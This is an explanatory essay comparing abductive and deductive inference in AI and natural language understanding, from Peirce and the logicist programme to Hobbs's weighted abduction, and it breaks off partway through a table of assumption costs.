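# Abduction versus deduction in language understanding and commonsense inference

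## What deduction and abduction each ask for

Deduction is inference to a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Abduction is inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, and the hypothesis may be wrong. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the word "abduction" in this sense. Hobbs, in *Abduction in Natural Language Understanding*, traces its use in artificial intelligence to the early 1970s, when researchers used it for medical diagnosis. In the mid-1980s several research groups, including Hobbs's, began applying it to language. They held that a reader understands a sentence by working out what would have to be true for it to make sense.

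Hobbs starts from two sentences with nearly the same syntax, "John drove down the street in a car" and "John drove down a street in Chicago". Readers take "in a car" to describe the driving and "in Chicago" to describe the street because of what they know about cars, streets and cities.

Deduction can explain part of this. A reader who knows that no street fits inside a car can rule out the absurd reading of the car sentence because it contradicts that premise. Neither reading of the Chicago sentence is absurd, since the street and the driving can both be in Chicago, yet readers still attach the phrase to the street. Ruling out contradictions is therefore not enough to explain the preference, and abduction is one proposal for what else readers do.

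### One rule, three inferences

Take the rule "if it rained, the lawn is wet". In logical notation it is P ⊃ Q, where P stands for "it rained" and Q for "the lawn is wet". Hobbs distinguishes deduction, induction and abduction by which pieces the reasoner starts with:

- Deduction: from P and P ⊃ Q, conclude Q. It rained, so the lawn is wet.
- Induction: from P and Q, usually over many instances, conclude P ⊃ Q. Rain and wet lawns keep turning up together, so rain wets lawns.
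- Abduction: from Q and P ⊃ Q, conclude P. The lawn is wet, so it rained.

Abduction infers P from Q and the rule "if P, then Q". As deduction, this is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because Q can be true without P. A wet lawn doesn't prove that it rained, since a sprinkler could have wet it. The inference is acceptable only when the reasoner treats P as an assumption that other explanations and later evidence can challenge.

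Induction and abduction are less distinct than they appear in the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), an inductive inference rests only on observed frequencies, while an abductive one appeals to what would explain the data. Someone who has seen many elephants, all of them grey, may conclude that all elephants are grey because that would best explain the observations. This inference is abductive even though its conclusion is a general rule.

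### The two tasks, stated exactly

Let T be the background theory, meaning the facts and general rules that a system already holds.

In deduction, the system receives the theory T and a query Q and must decide whether T entails Q (T ⊨ Q), meaning that Q is true in every situation in which all of T is true. According to *Propositional Definite Clauses*, part of artint.info's online AI textbook, a "no" answer does not mean that Q is false, because T may not contain enough information to settle the matter.

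In abduction, the system receives T and an observation O and must find a set of sentences H such that

- T ∪ H ⊨ O (the theory and the hypothesis together entail the observation), and
- T ∪ H is consistent.

Kakas gives this definition in *Abduction*. It requires H to be consistent with T because a contradiction entails everything, so an H that contradicted T would "explain" any observation. A deductive system adds the observation to T as a premise, while an abductive system keeps it outside T as something to derive.

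A theory of two rules is enough to show both tasks at work:

- If it rained, the lawn is wet.
- If the sprinkler was on, the lawn is wet.

Start with deduction. Add the fact that it rained, and "the lawn is wet" follows. Add instead the fact that the lawn is wet, and ask whether it rained. The answer is no. Ask whether the sprinkler was on, and it is no again. Ask whether at least one of the two happened, and the answer is still no, since nothing in T excludes dew or a burst pipe. (That last answer changes under the completion of the theory, which adds the statement that the listed causes are the only ones.)

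For abduction, the wet lawn moves out of T and becomes the observation O, and the only hypotheses allowed are "it rained" and "the sprinkler was on". The empty set fails because the two rules alone do not entail a wet lawn. Either hypothesis explains it, and so do both together. *Abduction*, on artint.info, calls an explanation minimal when no smaller part of it would also explain the observation. Rain alone and the sprinkler alone are therefore both minimal, and the definition does not favour either.

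Without the restriction to a short list of hypotheses, H could simply be "the lawn is wet", which entails the observation and contradicts nothing. Kakas raises this problem and also points out that H could be a new general theory with no connection to T. The usual remedy is to declare a class of *abducible* statements in advance and build H only from those. Whoever writes the theory chooses the class, and has to judge which statements would explain an observation, because entailment doesn't separate explanations from mere signs. For example, T might also contain the rule "if the gardener's boots are muddy, the lawn is wet", because muddy boots are a reliable sign of a wet lawn. Muddy boots would then entail the wet lawn without explaining it, and only their absence from the abducible class would keep them out of H.

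Kakas also allows integrity constraints, which are general statements that must hold whatever the system assumes. An introduction to *Abductive Logic Programming* extends the lawn example with the fact that the sun was shining and a constraint that rain and sunshine never occur together. Rain still entails the wet lawn but now violates the constraint, so the sprinkler is the only explanation left. Sunshowers do occur, however, and a false constraint like this one can rule out the true explanation.

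So far every hypothesis has been a particular fact, such as "it rained last night", and that is the usual case. Kakas assigns missing facts to abduction and new general rules to induction, and shows the two in sequence. The theory in the example contains a rule that anyone tired and poor is sad, and it lists three tired academics, two of them lecturers and one a student. The lecturers are sad and the student is not. Abduction yields the hypothesis that the lecturers are poor and the student isn't, and induction then generalises it to the rule that lecturers are poor. But the two-line definition does not limit H to facts, and logicians count both facts and rules as axioms, so "finding axioms" is a fair description of abduction whether H is a fact or a rule.

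### How a program finds a hypothesis, and why it may have to give it up

Programs commonly find H by backward chaining, which works from a statement to be proved back to the conditions of rules that would yield it. From "the lawn is wet", a deductive program looks for rules with that conclusion, finds two, and replaces its goal with "it rained" or "the sprinkler was on". If it then finds nothing that yields either of those, the proof fails. An abductive program runs the same search, but when it cannot prove a statement, it takes that statement as a hypothesis, provided the result is consistent. Hobbs credits this idea to Pople, whose 1973 method tried to prove a patient's symptoms and took the parts it could not prove as candidate diagnoses. Weighted abduction later refined the idea by assigning a penalty to each such assumption. The alternative to backward chaining is forward chaining, which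 starts from the known facts and derives everything that follows from them, relevant or not. Backward chaining considers only statements that could help prove the goal, though it can loop if one rule derives *a* from *b* and another derives *b* from *a*.

Abduction is defeasible, which means that a reasoner may have to withdraw the conclusion on learning more. In deduction, extra premises can add conclusions but never remove them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tim and Harry, who ended their friendship after a terrible row. Someone reports seeing them jogging together, and the natural conclusion is that they have made up. If we then learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss, that conclusion loses its support, even though all the earlier premises remain true.

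The lawn example shows the same thing if we add the rule that rain wets the street. If the street is dry, the rain hypothesis contradicts the evidence and the sprinkler remains, as in a similar case in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*. If the street is wet, rain explains both observations, so the minimal explanation leaves out the sprinkler even though no evidence counts against it. This is called "explaining away". In artint.info's example, a fire alarm goes off and there is also smoke. Fire explains both, so there is no need to suppose that someone tampered with the alarm.

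### Suspecting a hypothesis and accepting it

The formal definition specifies what counts as an explanation but not what a reasoner may do with one. For Peirce, an explanation gives the reasoner only a reason to suspect that it is true. In his schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reproduces, someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course", so there is reason to suspect A. In a passage that Hobbs quotes, Peirce adds that pure abduction never justifies accepting a hypothesis "otherwise than as an interrogation", meaning as a question to investigate. The reasoner then uses deduction to draw testable consequences from the hypothesis, and induction to judge it by how many of them hold up.

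Peirce treated the choice of which questions to pursue as a matter of economy. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901), he remarks that disproving a single hypothesis can take several able men their whole working lives, while in physics the possible hypotheses are sometimes infinite in number. He is concerned there with how much work a hypothesis takes to test, which is different from how improbable it is. An unlikely hypothesis may deserve to be tested first if one glance at the street would settle it.

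In 1965, the philosopher Gilbert Harman described a more demanding inference, which he called inference to the best explanation. Its premise, as The Information Philosopher quotes him, is that one hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other would, and its conclusion is that this hypothesis is true. The premise is now comparative, and the conclusion is a belief rather than a suspicion. Harman thought that his term matched "abduction" only approximately.

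Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, narrows the formula to the best explanation available at the time, and requires that it also be good enough, because scientists sometimes reject every candidate. "Best" could mean the likeliest explanation or what he calls the loveliest, the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. For example, saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely correct but explains almost nothing. Lipton argues for loveliness, because "infer the likeliest hypothesis" leaves out how people judge what is likely. On his account, they use scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity as guides to likelihood. He concedes that a critic can accept that lovely and likely explanations match and still hold that the inference depends on something else, such as ordinary probability.

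Peirce and Harman differ largely because they focus on different stages of inference. Hypothesis generation produces candidate explanations, and hypothesis selection chooses among them. Harman's inference starts with the candidates already available. Peirce claimed that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces a new idea, which sounds like generation, but the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that Peirce's schema does not generate hypotheses. The hypothesis A already appears in the second step, so someone must have thought of it beforehand. Frankfurt also rejected reading the schema as a filter that picks out hypotheses worth testing, since infinitely many might pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that "a matter of course" may require a satisfactory explanation, not just entailment, and that few hypotheses may offer one. That seems right, and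 the muddy boots example illustrates the same point about the formal definition.

If the true explanation is not among the candidates, choosing between them can only yield what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". No rule in the toy theory mentions a burst pipe, so no method of choosing can arrive at one. Backward chaining generates candidates only from rules that somebody has already written, so it captures rather little of what Peirce meant by a new idea.

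*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abductive reasoning in language models, found no agreed definition of the task. Some studies have a model pick the best explanation from a fixed list, and others have it write one from scratch. Both call the result abductive reasoning, but a good score on one task is weak evidence that a model will do well on the other.

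### A sentence as the thing to explain

To treat a sentence as an observation, a program first needs it as a formula. The logical form of a sentence is such a formula, and it leaves open whatever grammar alone cannot settle. For the car sentence, a simplified version is

drive(e, John) ∧ down(e, s) ∧ street(s) ∧ car(c) ∧ in(x, c)

Here *e* is the driving, *s* the street and *c* the car, and ∧ means "and". The unknown *x* is whatever is in the car, and grammar allows it to be either *e* or *s*.

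This formula takes the place of O. Suppose T contains a rule that people drive in cars. Working back from in(x, c), the program reaches a driving event, and the sentence already supplies one, so *x* is the driving. To make *x* the street instead, the program would have to assume that the street is in the car, because no rule leads to that. For the Chicago sentence, the useful rule is that streets are in cities, which makes *x* the street. The program doesn't need a separate procedure for attaching phrases in either case, and Hobbs claims more broadly that problems of interpretation are generally solved this way, as by-products of the proof. The result depends on which rules T contains. If T also has a rule that people drive in cities, the program can reach both readings of the Chicago sentence and has no basis yet for choosing between them.

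## How far deduction alone can go

The rule that people drive in cities left the program with two readings of the Chicago sentence and no basis for choosing between them. One response is that T was too small. If it held enough of what people know about streets, driving and the habits of writers, the right reading might follow as a theorem, without any assumptions. Many artificial intelligence researchers, including some who later took up abduction, worked with roughly this hope for about thirty years. Reichgelt (1987), reviewing the dispute that eventually divided them, lists Pat Hayes, John McCarthy, Bob Moore, James Allen and Jerry Hobbs as adherents, along with Drew McDermott, who had by then turned against the idea.

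### Programs that deduce what to do

McCarthy presented the founding proposal, *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958. It describes an "advice taker", a program that did not yet exist. The program would take in sentences of logic stating facts and a goal, and derive further sentences from them. It would store any statement it derived and carry out any command. A user could improve it just by telling it things, with little knowledge of how it worked.

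McCarthy's worked example is a trip to the airport. In words, the premises are these:

- I am at my desk. The desk and the car are at home, and both home and the airport are in the county.
- Whatever is at a place is also at any larger place that contains it.
- Home is a walkable place and the county is a drivable one.
- I can walk between two points in a walkable place. I can drive between two points in a drivable one if I am at the car and the car is at the starting point.
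- If a sequence of actions I can perform leads to something I want, I should do the first of them.

Once the theory also states that I want to be at the airport, the command do(go(desk, car, walking)) follows, and no step in the derivation is a guess. The last premise is crude, though. If the theory mentioned taxis too, the same premise would yield a command to phone for one, leaving the program with two commands and no way to compare them.

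Hayes wanted to do the same for all of everyday physics. His *Naive Physics Manifesto* (1979) proposed first writing down, in first-order logic, what people know about objects, containers, liquids and movement, and deciding later how a program would use that knowledge. He began with liquids. He described water running out of a tilted glass using "histories", which are regions of space with a beginning and an end in time.

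McCarthy's own camp had doubts about this. *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), a file on McCarthy's computer and evidently by McCarthy, describes Hayes's plan as "on the wrong track" because histories encumber a lot of reasoning that doesn't need them. According to the same file, ordinary physical reasoning has to do without a clear boundary around the thing observed, measurements, an exact theory, and the ability to do the calculations even if the numbers were available. Someone who drops a barometer off a building and times the fall can calculate the building's height from s = ½gt², but common sense has to choose that formula and decide what to time. The notes conclude that formalizing all this will take years and "probably require a touch of genius", though they still call logic "the only game in town".

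Cyc is the largest attempt to carry out the programme. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, and his staff spent decades writing commonsense knowledge in a logical language, mostly by hand. By 2023 it held tens of millions of assertions. A user enters a question as a formula and gets an answer with the chain of assertions that supports it. Cyc departed from the original plan in that most of its assertions hold only by default, so further information can defeat them. Its designers also departed from the plan by dividing it into "microtheories", which are each internally consistent but may contradict one another.

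### What a guarantee of truth is worth

Deduction guarantees that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. Hewitt (1986) describes the practical value of this guarantee well in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, although he was attacking the programme. Anyone can check a proof from its text alone, at any time and place, and confidence grows when several people check it separately. Readers can't check an explanation this way. To judge whether rain is the best explanation of a wet lawn, they need to know which alternatives the reasoner considered.

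Deduction guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true. The philosopher Ernest Adams showed that in a valid argument, the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that the individual premises are false. With twenty premises, each 99% certain, the conclusion is at least 80% certain. With a hundred such premises, that lower bound falls to zero, so the proof alone gives no assurance that the conclusion is true. Mathematics avoids this problem because its premises are stipulated or already proved, but everyday statements about lawns and roommates are rarely as certain.

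Hewitt's own objection is that deduction cannot determine which of two contradictory theories to trust. One engineering model of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant may entail that the plant is safe on 1 July 1987, and another may entail that it is not. Each proof is valid within its own small theory, which Hewitt also calls a "microtheory". Merging the theories makes things worse, because a contradiction entails everything. He proposes debate and negotiation between the theories instead. Cyc keeps such contradictions in separate microtheories, but a person or some further procedure still has to choose the microtheory for each question.

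### McDermott's argument that most reasoning is not deductive

McDermott had written papers and a textbook in the logicist spirit before he published *A Critique of Pure Reason* in the journal *Computational Intelligence* in 1987. He first reconstructs the case for logic as a chain of steps, each of which looks harmless:

1. Intelligent programs must rest on a great deal of knowledge.
2. The programs must represent that knowledge somehow.
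3. Researchers can and should write the knowledge down before they write the programs, because otherwise they will shortchange the knowledge to suit the program.
4. Logic is the right notation, since it gives a formula a meaning that does not depend on what any program does with it.
5. Without a program to run, the test of such a theory is what follows from it. The theory is good if it entails the conclusions that people draw.

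The fifth step works only if a significant share of what people infer is deduction. If it isn't, the number of theorems that follow from the axioms has no bearing on whether the axioms capture what people know. But McDermott writes that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". One of his examples is inferring from an empty soda cup what emptied it, which is abduction. Another is planning, where people reasonably act on plans that they could not prove will work.

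McDermott then considers six defences of the programme. The most relevant to abduction is the "metatheory" defence. It accepts that the interesting inferences are not deductions from facts about the world, and adds a second deductive theory about which inferences to draw from those facts. McDermott finds nothing general to put in this second theory, and far too much to put in for each particular case. By the time the theory is rich enough to be useful, he thinks, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all". That troubled him because it meant giving up a program-independent statement of what people know.

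The journal printed the paper with replies. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, opens by judging McDermott too reasonable to become a fierce opponent of the view he has given up. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agrees that most reasoning is not deductive but is less pessimistic about it. He treats reasoning as something an agent does, like walking. He argues that almost none of the conclusions that follow from a set of beliefs are worth deriving, and that the beliefs alone do not determine which ones are. Two agents with identical beliefs could be "competent or comatose", depending on what they want. An inference therefore needs to be rational given the agent's aims, and rational inferences are typically not deductive. Doyle would still write knowledge down in advance, but he would include preferences and plans as well as facts.

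Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, think McDermott did not go far enough. They argue that logic can make the soundness of a line of reasoning explicit, but cannot generate candidate solutions or judge which is better. These are the two stages of abduction, although Bobrow and Stefik are writing about planning and problem-solving in general. They would leave both tasks to search procedures that use knowledge about the particular problem, and use logic to examine the result. They also reject the third step. In their experience of building expert systems, much of what an expert knows is in no textbook and emerges only when the expert watches a program behave stupidly. Cyc's builders might well have agreed with this point about expert knowledge.

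On McCarthy's side, the *Notes* grant that the soda cup inference "includes something other than deduction" and add that deduction is also essential to it. I think the best answer anyone gave McDermott is in *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), another file from the same collection.

One argument is that we should ask which inferences deduction can usefully carry out, rather than which inferences are deductions. Someone who sees that a triangle has equal sides may conclude by eye that its angles are equal, but Euclid's axioms make the same conclusion a theorem. Similarly, nobody could deduce that an ALGOL program tests for prime numbers until ALGOL had a formal semantics. On this view, the soda cup inference could also become a deduction once someone formalizes the knowledge it relies on.

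Almost any inference becomes a deduction if one adds the right premise, so the reply usefully shifts the dispute to what that premise would be and how a reasoner could arrive at it. The repairs that logicians made in the late 1970s and 1980s all supply such a premise.

### Birds, penguins and Nixon

Birds generally fly, but the universal law "all birds fly" is false because penguins don't. If the law lists every exception, a reasoner who knows only that Tweety is a bird can't use it to deduce that Tweety flies, because the reasoner can't prove that Tweety is not a penguin, an ostrich or a bird with a broken wing.

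Raymond Reiter's default logic adds a new kind of rule to the theory:

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

A default rule lets a program conclude that *x* flies if *x* is a bird and its flying is consistent with the rest of the program's theory. Given only that Tweety is a bird, the program concludes that Tweety flies. If it is also given that Tweety is a penguin, flying would contradict the rest of the theory, so the default no longer applies and the program withdraws the conclusion.

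McCarthy's circumscription gets a similar effect with ordinary rules. It introduces a predicate *ab*, for "abnormal", and states that any bird that is not abnormal flies. (Hobbs's "et cetera" conditions, which stand for whatever a rule leaves out, do a similar job in abductive programs.) It then adds an axiom stating that as few things are abnormal as the theory allows:

T(ab, z) ∧ ¬∃p, z′ [T(p, z′) ∧ p < ab]

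Here *z* stands for the other predicates, whose extensions may change, and p < ab means that *p* applies only to abnormal things, but not to all of them. The axiom rules out any situation in which a smaller set of abnormal things would also satisfy T. If the only fact in T is that Tweety is a bird, nothing has to be abnormal, and "Tweety flies" follows deductively from T and the axiom. The conclusion is defeasible because the axiom depends on T, so adding a fact to T replaces the axiom with a different one.

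The extra premise can be too strong. Every penguin is an abnormal bird, so if T has the rule about penguins but names no penguins, circumscription implies that no penguins exist. Holding the set of penguins fixed while minimising abnormality prevents this, but then Tweety might be a penguin, and the program no longer concludes that Tweety flies.

Defaults can also conflict. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both. In default logic, either rule can be applied first and block the other, so there are two acceptable sets of beliefs, and Nixon is a pacifist in only one of them. Under circumscription, Nixon must be either an abnormal Quaker or an abnormal Republican, which doesn't settle whether he is a pacifist. A cautious reasoner draws no conclusion, while a bold one chooses an answer for reasons the logic doesn't supply. The Chicago sentence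 has the same kind of conflict, between a default for driving and another for streets.

Hanks and McDermott found an unexpected conflict of this kind in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986). Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a man named Fred. The only default is that things stay as they are unless something makes them change. In the expected story, the gun is still loaded after the wait and the shot kills Fred, which breaks the default once, when Fred stops being alive. In another story, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives, which also breaks the default only once. The logics they tested gave no reason to choose the first story over the second, although any reader would choose the first. This became known as the Yale shooting problem, and McDermott based much of his case against nonmonotonic logic on it.

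The logicists fixed the problem quickly. The *Notes* report that McCarthy's group alone had already produced two formalisms that correctly predicted Fred's death. In Vladimir Lifschitz's version, a fact changes only when an action causes the change, and the only causes are those the theory lists. The theory does not list waiting as a way to unload a gun, so the gun stays loaded. McCarthy was unimpressed by the prospect of further puzzles and predicted that anyone who devised a better formalism would end up "reintroducing most of logic". McDermott remained unconvinced, granting on a mailing list in November 2003 that some nonmonotonic inferences can be read as abbreviated deductions, but maintaining that in practice such inference is "a device for escaping deduction".

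### Completing the lawn theory

Lifschitz's assumption that the listed causes are the only ones has an older and simpler relative, the completion of a theory, which Keith Clark introduced in 1978. If the rules for *q* have the conditions B₁ to Bₙ, completion replaces them with a single statement, q ≡ B₁ ∨ … ∨ Bₙ. For the lawn this gives

wet ≡ rain ∨ sprinkler

or "the lawn is wet if and only if it rained or the sprinkler was on". The original rules ran only from causes to effects. The completed one also runs backwards. From the fact that the lawn is wet, "it rained or the sprinkler was on" now follows deductively. If someone reports that the sprinkler was off, so does "it rained". A wet street adds a second completed rule, street-wet ≡ rain, and an observer who finds both the lawn and the street wet gets (rain ∨ sprinkler) ∧ rain, which simplifies to rain.

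So the inference that defined abduction in the previous section has become a valid argument. To work out how general this is, Console, Theseider Dupré and Torasso (1991), in *On the Relationship between Abduction and Deduction*, compared two definitions. One is the familiar one in terms of T and H. In the other, the explanations are a logical consequence of the observation and the completed theory. Completion applies only to predicates that are not abducible, such as "wet". The program replaces each of these with its listed causes, then replaces those with theirs, and stops when only abducible statements such as "rain" and "sprinkler" remain. The resulting formula sums up all the explanations at once, and for the lawn it is "rain or sprinkler". They proved that the two definitions agree for theories of considerable expressive power. Kurt Konolige's *Abduction versus Closure in Causal Theories*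 (1992) compared the same two approaches for theories of cause and effect. He also found that they match in simple cases, and that completion requires more knowledge from whoever writes the theory, who has to know all the causes.

The lawn example shows where the match between deduction and abduction fails. Suppose a burst pipe wets the lawn on a dry night with the sprinkler off. The completed theory now contradicts the evidence, so a program that reasons from both could deduce anything. An abductive program working from the original rules finds no explanation. It also misses the true cause, but its rules remain consistent with the evidence, and it can report that it failed.

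Circular rules cause a different problem. Suppose rain or humid air makes the lawn wet, and a wet lawn makes the air humid. Completion gives wet ≡ rain ∨ humid and humid ≡ wet. Both formulas can hold without rain if the lawn is wet and the air is humid, since each accounts for the other, so "it rained" doesn't follow from the wet lawn. An abductive program in which rain is the only abducible statement does return rain, because it can't derive the wet lawn without assuming rain.

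Even when everything matches, the deduced conclusion is "rain or sprinkler". Someone deciding whether to turn off a tap wants to know which, and completion doesn't rank one above the other. It does make explicit an assumption that abductive reasoners tend to leave unstated, that the explanation is among the ones they have thought of. If that assumption is wrong, which is van Fraassen's "bad lot" problem, the completed theory has a false premise.

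### Deductive rivals: plans and discourse

Henry Kautz and James Allen applied this approach to inferring people's plans from their actions. Their *Generalized Plan Recognition* (1986) starts from a library of plans, each with its steps, and uses circumscription to add two assumptions: that the plans in the library are the only reasons for taking a step, and that people are carrying out as few plans as will account for the observed actions. Conclusions then follow by deduction. For example, someone making marinara sauce must be making either spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara, and someone boiling spaghetti must be making either spaghetti marinara or spaghetti with pesto. If one cook does both and has only one plan, the dish is spaghetti marinara. The method supports only conclusions that follow from the evidence and the assumptions, but when several plans remain possible, it can still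 deduce what they have in common.

In another of Kautz's examples, people get guns to hunt or to rob banks, and they go to banks to rob them or to cash cheques. When a man gets a gun and then goes to a bank, the program deduces a robbery because that single plan explains both steps. A hunter who needs cash is surely more common than a bank robber, but that explanation involves two plans, so the assumption of fewest plans excludes it regardless of how likely it is. The inference is valid, but the added premise is a problem because it treats a rough preference for simple explanations as a fact about the man.

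Alex Lascarides and Nicholas Asher built the most developed deductive rival for language itself. *Temporal Interpretation, Discourse Relations and Commonsense Entailment* (1993) deals with pairs of sentences such as these:

- Max stood up. John greeted him.
- Max fell. John pushed him.

"Max stood up. John greeted him" and "Max fell. John pushed him" have the same grammar, yet readers take the greeting to come after the standing and the push to come before the fall. Lascarides and Asher explain this with a logic of defaults. Under one default, two connected sentences normally narrate events in the order in which they happened, which gives the right order for the first pair. Under a second default, if a text connects Max's fall with John's pushing him, the push normally caused the fall. A further rule, which has no exceptions, is that causes come before their effects. Both defaults apply to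 the second pair, and they conflict. The condition of the second default includes that of the first and adds to it, so the second is more specific and overrides the first, just as "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly". They call this the Penguin Principle.

Lascarides and Asher also use the Nixon pattern. When two defaults conflict and neither is more specific, the logic yields no connection between the sentences, and they predict that the text will sound incoherent, as in "Max won the race in record time. He was home with the cup." This is an advantage over abduction, which can nearly always connect the sentences by assuming something more and so needs a separate account of why some texts sound wrong.

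General knowledge contains something like "pushing people makes them fall", which runs from cause to effect. An abductive reader reads about the fall and works back to the push. The default of Lascarides and Asher instead starts from a fall and a push in a connected text and concludes that the push caused the fall. Whoever wrote that default had already done the abduction and stored the answer as a premise. Practised readers may handle familiar pairs of events in this way. For an unfamiliar pair, the program needs either another such default or a general one broad enough to cover it. Theorem provers applied to textual entailment later faced the same shortage of premises.

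### The deduction inside abduction

Abduction also depends on deduction, because every step of its formal definition except the choice of H is deductive. A program has to construct a proof to show that T ∪ H entails O. To show that T ∪ H is consistent, it has to establish that no proof of a contradiction exists, and no procedure can do this in every case for first-order logic. In *Metamodeling abduction*, Nepomuceno and Soler Toscano (2009) describe the common view that abduction is backward deduction with extra conditions, and point out that there is more than one kind of deduction, each with a matching kind of abduction.

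Abductive logic programming combines abduction and deduction in working software, using ordinary rules, abducible statements and integrity constraints. Suppose the rules give three routes to American citizenship: being born in the country, being born abroad and naturalised while living in the United States, or being born abroad to a citizen mother and registered. John's mother Mary is a citizen, and a constraint states that John does not live in the United States. To explain how John could be a citizen, the program works backwards along each route and collects the conditions it cannot prove. The constraint eliminates naturalisation, leaving two explanations: John was born in the United States, or he was born abroad and registered. Both the derivation and the elimination follow entirely from the rules and constraints.

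Such a program can also reproduce the default reasoning about birds. It needs a rule that a bird flies if it is a "normal flier", which is abducible, and a constraint that nothing is both a normal flier and a penguin. For an ordinary bird, the program may assume normality and conclude that the bird flies. For a penguin, the same assumption violates the constraint. Kave Eshghi and Robert Kowalski showed in 1989 that negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when the program fails to prove it, can likewise be understood as making assumptions subject to constraints.

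The translation also works in reverse. For each abducible statement *p*, a programmer adds an opposite, *negp*, and two rules saying that *p* holds if *negp* does not, and that *negp* holds if *p* does not. Each pair of rules has two stable solutions, one with *p* and one without. With rain and the sprinkler as the abducible statements, the lawn theory has four solutions. A solver uses only the rules to work out whether the lawn is wet in each solution, and discards the one where it is dry. This leaves rain alone, the sprinkler alone, and both together.

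Results like these are why the writer Erik Larson regards abductive logic programming as deduction in disguise. His description fits the solver's work on each candidate, but not the next step for a reader of the Chicago sentence, which is to choose one of the remaining candidates. The rules allow all three solutions for the lawn, so a program that must act on one of them needs a weight for each assumption.

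## Interpreting a sentence by assuming what cannot be proved

In the 1980s, Mark Stickel of SRI International, a research institute in California, devised a way to score assumptions. He and Jerry Hobbs were working there on TACITUS, a program for reading "casualty reports", which are terse messages about broken machinery. In 1988, Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues combined the scores with a theorem prover in *Interpretation as Abduction* and proposed that interpreting a sentence means searching for its best proof. Their much longer 1993 journal article of the same title calls the method weighted abduction and defines the interpretation of a text as the minimal explanation of why the text would be true.

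On this account, a hearer interprets a sentence by proving its logical form from knowledge that speaker and hearer share. The hearer must also prove that the sentence meets the conditions words place on one another (only a person can make a phone call), though a word may stand for something related to what it names. The hearer merges statements that repeat each other and assumes whatever remains unproved.

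Most sentences mix old information with new. Hobbs and colleagues write that an utterance has "one foot in mutual belief and one foot in the speaker's private beliefs". The hearer can prove the old information, which ties the sentence to things both people already know about, but has to assume the new information. A hearer who could prove the whole sentence would learn nothing from it. Stickel (1991), in *A Prolog-Like Inference System*, likewise treats the assumptions that would make the logical form provable as what the hearer should learn from the sentence.

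Weighted abduction changes the definition of abduction by letting the hearer assume any part of the sentence outright. In the wet lawn example, a list of abducible statements ruled out "the lawn is wet" as an empty explanation of itself. Weighted abduction allows that explanation, and the hearer should often accept it, because someone who mentions a wet lawn may simply be reporting it. As Schüller (2015) points out in *Modeling Variations of First-Order Horn Abduction in Answer Set Programming*, some explanation therefore always exists. The difficulty is finding the best one, which now depends mostly on the weights given to assumptions rather than on a list of what may be assumed.

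### "The Boston office called"

The grammar of "The Boston office called" leaves three questions open: which office the speaker means, how it is connected with Boston, and who made the call, since offices can't. The last is a case of metonymy, in which a word for one thing stands for something related to it. Hobbs sets all three aside and just tries to prove the logical form, which is roughly

call(e, x) ∧ person(x) ∧ rel(x, y) ∧ office(y) ∧ nn(z, y) ∧ Boston(z)

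Here *e* is the call, *x* the caller, *y* the office and *z* Boston. The condition person(x) comes from the verb. The predicate *rel* allows the caller to be something other than the office, provided the two are related. The predicate *nn* stands for the unstated relation between "Boston" and "office".

Suppose that speaker and hearer share the following knowledge:

- There is a city of Boston, B.
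- There is an office, O, and it is in Boston.
- John is a person, and he works for O.
- A compound noun can express the relation "in": in(y, z) ⊃ nn(z, y).
- An organisation can stand for someone who works for it: works-for(x, y) ⊃ rel(x, y).

The proof then goes through the formula piece by piece.

| To be proved | How the program proves it | What this settles |
|---|---|---|
| Boston(z) | Known fact | *z* is the city |
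| office(y) | Known fact | *y* is the office O |
| nn(z, y) | Backward chaining to in(y, z), a known fact | The office is in Boston |
| rel(x, y) | Backward chaining to works-for(x, y), a known fact | *x* is John |
| person(x) | Known fact | John can make a call |
| call(e, x) | No fact or rule yields it, so the program assumes it | This is the news |

The resulting interpretation is that John, who works for the office in Boston, called. This answers all three questions, although the program has no separate procedure for any of them. Hobbs contrasts this with other abductive work of the time. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman wrote specific procedures for specific interpretation problems, and Peter Norvig and Robert Wilensky treated abduction as one process among many.

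A deductive system would instead add the logical form to T as a premise. It could then conclude that some person connected with some office, which is somehow connected with Boston, made a call. It could not conclude that this office is O, because there might be another office in Boston that the hearer has never heard of. The abductive proof is also valid, because the facts, the rules and the assumed call entail the logical form. Using it to interpret the sentence means guessing that these are the facts the speaker had in mind.

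The example is also fairly easy for the method because the hearer knows of only one office and one employee. If Mary works there too, "John called" and "Mary called" have equally good proofs, but a sensible reader would conclude only that somebody from the office called.

### What an assumption costs

In the Boston sentence, only one statement could not be proved. Usually the program has a choice of what to assume, so Hobbs and colleagues give each piece of the logical form an assumption cost based on how the sentence presents that piece. They illustrate this with an actual casualty report, "Disengaged compressor after lube-oil alarm."

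| How the sentence presents the information | Assumption cost |
|---|---|
| Definite noun phrase ("the compressor") | $10 |
| Noun without an article ("compressor") | $5 |
| Indefinite noun phrase ("a compressor") | $1 |
| Verb or other non-nominal expression ("disengaged") | $3 |
| Condition that a word imposes ("after" requires an event) | $10 |
| Unexplained relation ("lube-oil" to "alarm") | $20 |

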